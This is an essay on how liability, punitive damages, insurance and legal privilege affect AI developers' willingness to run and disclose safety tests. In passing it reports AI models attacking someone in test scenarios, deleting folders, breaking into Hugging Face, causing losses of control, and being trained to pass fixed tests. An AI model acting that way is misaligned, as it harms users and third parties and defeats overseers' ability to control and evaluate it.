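Courts can award punitive damages on top of the victim's compensation, but not for carelessness alone. California requires clear and convincing evidence of fraud, oppression or malice, and malice includes conscious disregard for other people's safety. A corporation pays punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault or approved the conduct. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional.

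*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) shows how a company's own tests can count against it. A boy suffered severe burns when another car hit a Ford Pinto from behind and the Pinto's fuel tank leaked. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness, and the fixes would have cost a few dollars per car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. An appeals court upheld the reduced award, partly because Ford's managers had known about the weakness from the tests.

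A developer that never runs a test still has to compensate victims if a careful company would have run it, but it generally owes punitive damages only if it was actually aware of the danger. The table gives invented figures for an accident that causes $10 million in harm.

| What the developer did | Chance of losing | Damages if it loses | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran no test | 50% | $10 million | $5 million |
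| Saw a worrying result and released the agent unchanged | 90% | $40 million | $36 million |

A developer that will fix whatever it finds should still test, because it can then prevent the accident. Developers are most tempted to skip a test when the result may be ambiguous or expensive to act on. Alignment tests often produce such results, as when a model attacks somebody while stating that the scenario is fake. California's rule about officers also gives a company a reason to keep bad results from its senior managers.

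Deliberate ignorance does not fully protect a laboratory. If an email shows that a manager cancelled a test to avoid learning the answer, a jury could treat the cancellation itself as conscious disregard, so the laboratory is better protected when nobody writes down the reason.

### The precedent of toxic products

Wendy Wagner described this problem in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). A plaintiff who blames a chemical for his cancer must prove that it can cause that cancer, and the manufacturer is often the only party with the means and opportunity to do the research early. The claim will probably fail if the manufacturer does no research, so a manufacturer that does some may be paying for the plaintiff's evidence. Margaret Berger made a similar argument the same year in *Eliminating General Causation*, which Ramakrishnan cites for the view that testing and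 disclosure may not be in a company's interest.

The record on chemicals is consistent with the view that liability discourages companies from producing or publishing safety data. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency found no publicly available data on basic toxicity for 43% of the chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest volumes. Liability was hardly the only cause, since research also costs money and bad results put off customers.

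Ramakrishnan thinks the temptation may be stronger for AI developers because federal agencies can demand tests or safety information from makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods, but there is no comparable regime for AI. He sees no reason to think AI developers are much more altruistic than other manufacturers, though he does not assume they are purely selfish.

However, ignorance protects an AI developer less than it protects a chemical company. A cancer may appear decades after exposure and have many possible causes, whereas logs often show which agent deleted a folder. Outsiders can also test a model once it is public. Victims have less of this evidence when a company uses a model only internally or publishes its weights. A developer's records may identify the model a hacker used through its service, but if he downloaded the weights, his victims may never be able to prove which model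 he used. The causation rule therefore favors the riskier kind of release, though Ramakrishnan notes that negligence partly offsets this because a jury can find the open release itself careless.

Frontier developers also publish results that a company following Wagner's logic would never have looked for, such as those from Anthropic's search of its own transcripts. After the Hugging Face break-in, several developers were investigating possible losses of control, which eventually numbered in the thousands, according to the complaint by Platkin LLP. Developers may publish such results because they want a reputation for candour, or because they fear that staff would reveal what the company hid.

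A company's candid statements can be used against it in court. The same complaint quotes a statement about catastrophic harm that Anthropic had made to investors that week. And if California's allegation about undisclosed incidents at OpenAI is right, the public learns of only some incidents. These companies therefore don't closely fit the toxic-products pattern of refusing to look, but they may still withhold part of what they find. No jury has yet used a system card to justify a large award, so their openness has not been tested by one.

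### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

A bankrupt company pays the same whether it has done $1 trillion of damage or $5 trillion. Suppose the developer in Ramakrishnan's earlier example, choosing between a 1% risk of each, is worth $900 billion. Under strict liability, its expected cost is $9 billion either way, so it takes the more dangerous option, which is more profitable.

Under negligence, the developer's choice affects its chance of escaping liability. If a jury would blame it 90% of the time for the larger disaster but only 40% of the time for the smaller, its expected costs are $8.1 billion and $3.6 billion, so choosing the safer option saves it an expected $4.5 billion. That incentive is better than none but far too small, since the dangerous option adds $40 billion of expected harm to other people.

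Ramakrishnan also gives figures for the safety regimes from the earlier discussion of the Hand formula, applied to a developer that has only $5 billion but could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. He concludes that negligence liability gives this developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regime. The table adds the cost of each regime to the developer's expected liability, assuming that courts make no mistakes.

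| Regime | Strict liability | Negligence, if care requires the advanced regime | Negligence, if care requires the comprehensive regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced regime if courts accept that as sufficient, because it can then avoid liability by spending another $40 million. But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive regime, and if a court insisted on that, the developer would choose the basic one again. Ramakrishnan's conclusion therefore holds if courts require the advanced regime but not if they require the comprehensive one, unless the developer also cares about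 something besides its costs, such as its reputation.

Richer companies have more to lose, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at about $131 billion. For a developer with that much at stake, the comprehensive regime would be cheapest under strict liability, and also under negligence if courts required that regime. For the largest developers, insolvency therefore weakens the incentive mainly in disasters that cause trillions of dollars in harm, the scale Ramakrishnan considers.

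The prospect of bankruptcy can also make a company more reckless after a disaster. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that knows it has caused enormous harm but has not yet lost in court. It might rush out an even more powerful model, hoping to earn enough to survive the judgment. The company would have little to lose by trying, because it would probably go bankrupt otherwise.

### What insurers will and will not cover

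Insurance can pay victims when the developer cannot, but it may not cover a catastrophe. In its S-1, the document a company files before offering shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Anthropic also said that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

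Losses smaller than a worst-case AI disaster have already exceeded Anthropic's insurance. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In the filing, Anthropic also discloses that it has promised to cover other parties' losses without any upper limit. EconoFact, a site that explains economic policy, recounts a 2025 report that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as it might need for lawsuits over emerging risks. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims instead. A developer that pays its own claims keeps its full incentive to prevent them, up to the point of bankruptcy.

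Two other insurers, Great American and W. R. Berkley, have asked regulators to let them exclude broad AI liabilities from corporate policies, according to AllMind AI's *AI is too risky to insure*. They fear that a single fault in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If the web designer who used the agent was also careless, the photographer could sue him, but with such an exclusion his policy might no longer pay.

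In principle, an insurer could also improve testing. LawAI, a research institute, compares this with fire insurance. A homeowner gets only part of the benefit of a fire-resistant house, but an insurer that covers the whole street also benefits when a fire does not spread to the neighbors. An insurer that covered several developers might likewise pay for research on alignment tests that no single developer would fund.

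Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are sceptical that liability and insurance will make AI companies safer. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2026), they draw on the experience of cybersecurity, where both had seemed likely to improve safety. Some of the evidence on cyber insurance supports their doubts. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security well enough to control risk. The news site Semafor reports that cyber insurers responded to massive losses in the 2010s by raising premiums, narrowing cover and using better data. The first two measures can protect an insurer even if its customers remain just as easy to hack.

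Because there are only a few frontier developers, an insurer could inspect each one far more closely than it could inspect thousands of ordinary businesses, but it would need to know what to look for. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re considers standard model evaluations poorly suited to setting premiums, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests that the US government ask insurers to estimate the losses from hypothetical AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorist attacks. That would help insurers estimate the size of a loss, but it would help them much less in judging whether a particular developer's tests make a loss less likely.

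### What a developer can keep out of court

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers that seek or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine generally protects material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected what employees had told the company's lawyers, but said the other side could still ask those employees what had happened.

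The company cannot hide a failed disk-space test by copying a lawyer into the email, because the engineers ran the test to build a better agent, not to get legal advice. A federal court used similar reasoning in 2020 when it ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had hired the experts who wrote the report, but the bank would have wanted a similar one even without a lawsuit.

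Companies can respond to liability by writing less. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in cybersecurity for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited who could see the findings, and sometimes asked for no written report. A developer that investigated a misaligned agent this way might improve its position in court but prevent the engineers who had to fix the agent from learning exactly what was wrong.

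Although the rule on later fixes stops the photographer from using the company's repairs to prove that it was careless, many courts still admit the investigation that led to them. The rule protects the company if it only adds a confirmation step before deletions, but if it first reruns the test and records 4 failures in 30 runs, it may have produced evidence for her. In California the rule also does not apply to strict products liability, as the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974).

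### How practice is changing

These incentives should make developers' formal records longer. Kierans and colleagues' comparison with nuclear power supports this prediction, since they cite research which found that good records of how a company governs risk can reduce its liability and improve its access to insurance and financing. Anthropic's share-offering documents show the effect of liability to investors, who can be owed damages when a company hides important risks. The documents' section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. A long document may still not serve the people at risk. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to anyone other than investors.

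Candid internal memos will probably become rarer, but this is hard to check because outsiders can't count memos that were never written. The cybersecurity interviews are the best evidence for this prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic's frank published accounts of their accidents in 2026 are evidence against it, although lawyers may have reviewed them in full.

Developers may also favour tests that look good in court. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI pleaded that GPT-4o had passed its mental-health testing, "as shown by the safety scorecard" it publishes. A scorecard is easy to show a jury, whereas an open-ended search for unknown faults may produce long, disturbing transcripts and no score. OpenAI's pleading shows that a passing score has legal value, which gives a developer a reason to prefer tests it expects to pass. It does not show that OpenAI chose its tests for that reason.

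Liability could make developers more or less willing to use outside evaluators, and the evidence is mixed. A respected outsider makes a good witness for a careful developer, but can also write a damaging report that privilege does not cover. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to embed outside evaluators in the company, yet it released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. If developers do use outside evaluators more, liability may not be the cause, because the White House is also pressing them to hire auditors.

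### Making ignorance more expensive

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that injures somebody after failing to discover or disclose the harm. The extra amount would have to offset what the developer gained by not looking. If a lack of evidence cuts a victim's chance of winning from 60% to 20%, triple damages would restore the developer's expected payment. They would not help a victim who has no chance of proving the claim, and would do little to deter a company that ordinary damages would already bankrupt.

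Wagner would address the missing evidence more directly by requiring a manufacturer that had not done basic safety testing to disprove causation once the plaintiff had shown that the product might have caused the injury. Berger would go further and base liability on the failure to develop and disclose important information about risk, without requiring proof that the product can cause the disease. Berger's proposal would remove the obstacle that defeated the claim in *Valentine*, but it could make a company pay for injuries it did not cause. Wagner's seems more suitable for AI, because a developer that had kept its model could rerun the test to defend itself.

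Ramakrishnan also suggests penalising a developer that causes harm without having hired competent, independent investigators. A court can establish whether a company hired investigators much more easily than whether it investigated thoroughly enough. But a developer could choose friendly evaluators and give them little time. For catastrophes, he would consider making officers and directors personally liable if they had not hired outsiders. They could never pay for all the damage, but they would still risk their own savings when the company had little left to lose.

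He also raises the possibility of penalizing a developer for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used, if the omission plausibly caused a catastrophe. This would give each developer a strong reason to study its rivals' safety work. But it would come close to letting the most cautious company set the standard for all of them, even for tests that are not worth their cost.

The opposite approach is to reduce the legal risk of reporting bad results. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to that system can usually avoid a penalty. A similar law could stop plaintiffs from using a developer's prompt report of a bad test result to obtain punitive damages, unless the developer then ignored an obvious danger. Plaintiffs should still be able to use the result to prove ordinary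 negligence. Otherwise the photographer would lose her best evidence, and developers could report a fault just to keep it out of court.

On the earlier figures, removing punitive damages would cut the expected payment of a developer that saw an ambiguous result from $36 million to $9 million, which is still more than the $5 million it would expect to pay if it had never tested. Doubling the damages for failing to test would raise the $5 million to $10 million, so the developer would no longer expect to pay less by not testing. Protection for honest reports therefore works better when combined with a penalty for not testing.

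Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability will be enough. In a 2024 newspaper article, he argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. By 2026 he thought highly dangerous capabilities were emerging, and he now wants the law to require developers to investigate risks and to give independent experts or officials the power to check their work. If testing were compulsory, developers could no longer gain a legal advantage by not investigating a risk, and they would have a reason to test before an accident happened.

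A common requirement would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being more careful than a rival. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warned investors that delaying a release for more testing could hurt its competitive position. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company has since delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks. A company that already tests heavily may gain from imposing the same costs on its competitors, but that does not make the requirement a bad one.

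The law should require developers to search for specified kinds of harm, let outside evaluators choose some of the scenarios, and keep the results. A fixed list of compulsory tests would soon go out of date, and developers could train their models to pass it. The duty should begin before internal use, because a law that applied only to public releases would not have covered the research models that broke into Hugging Face.
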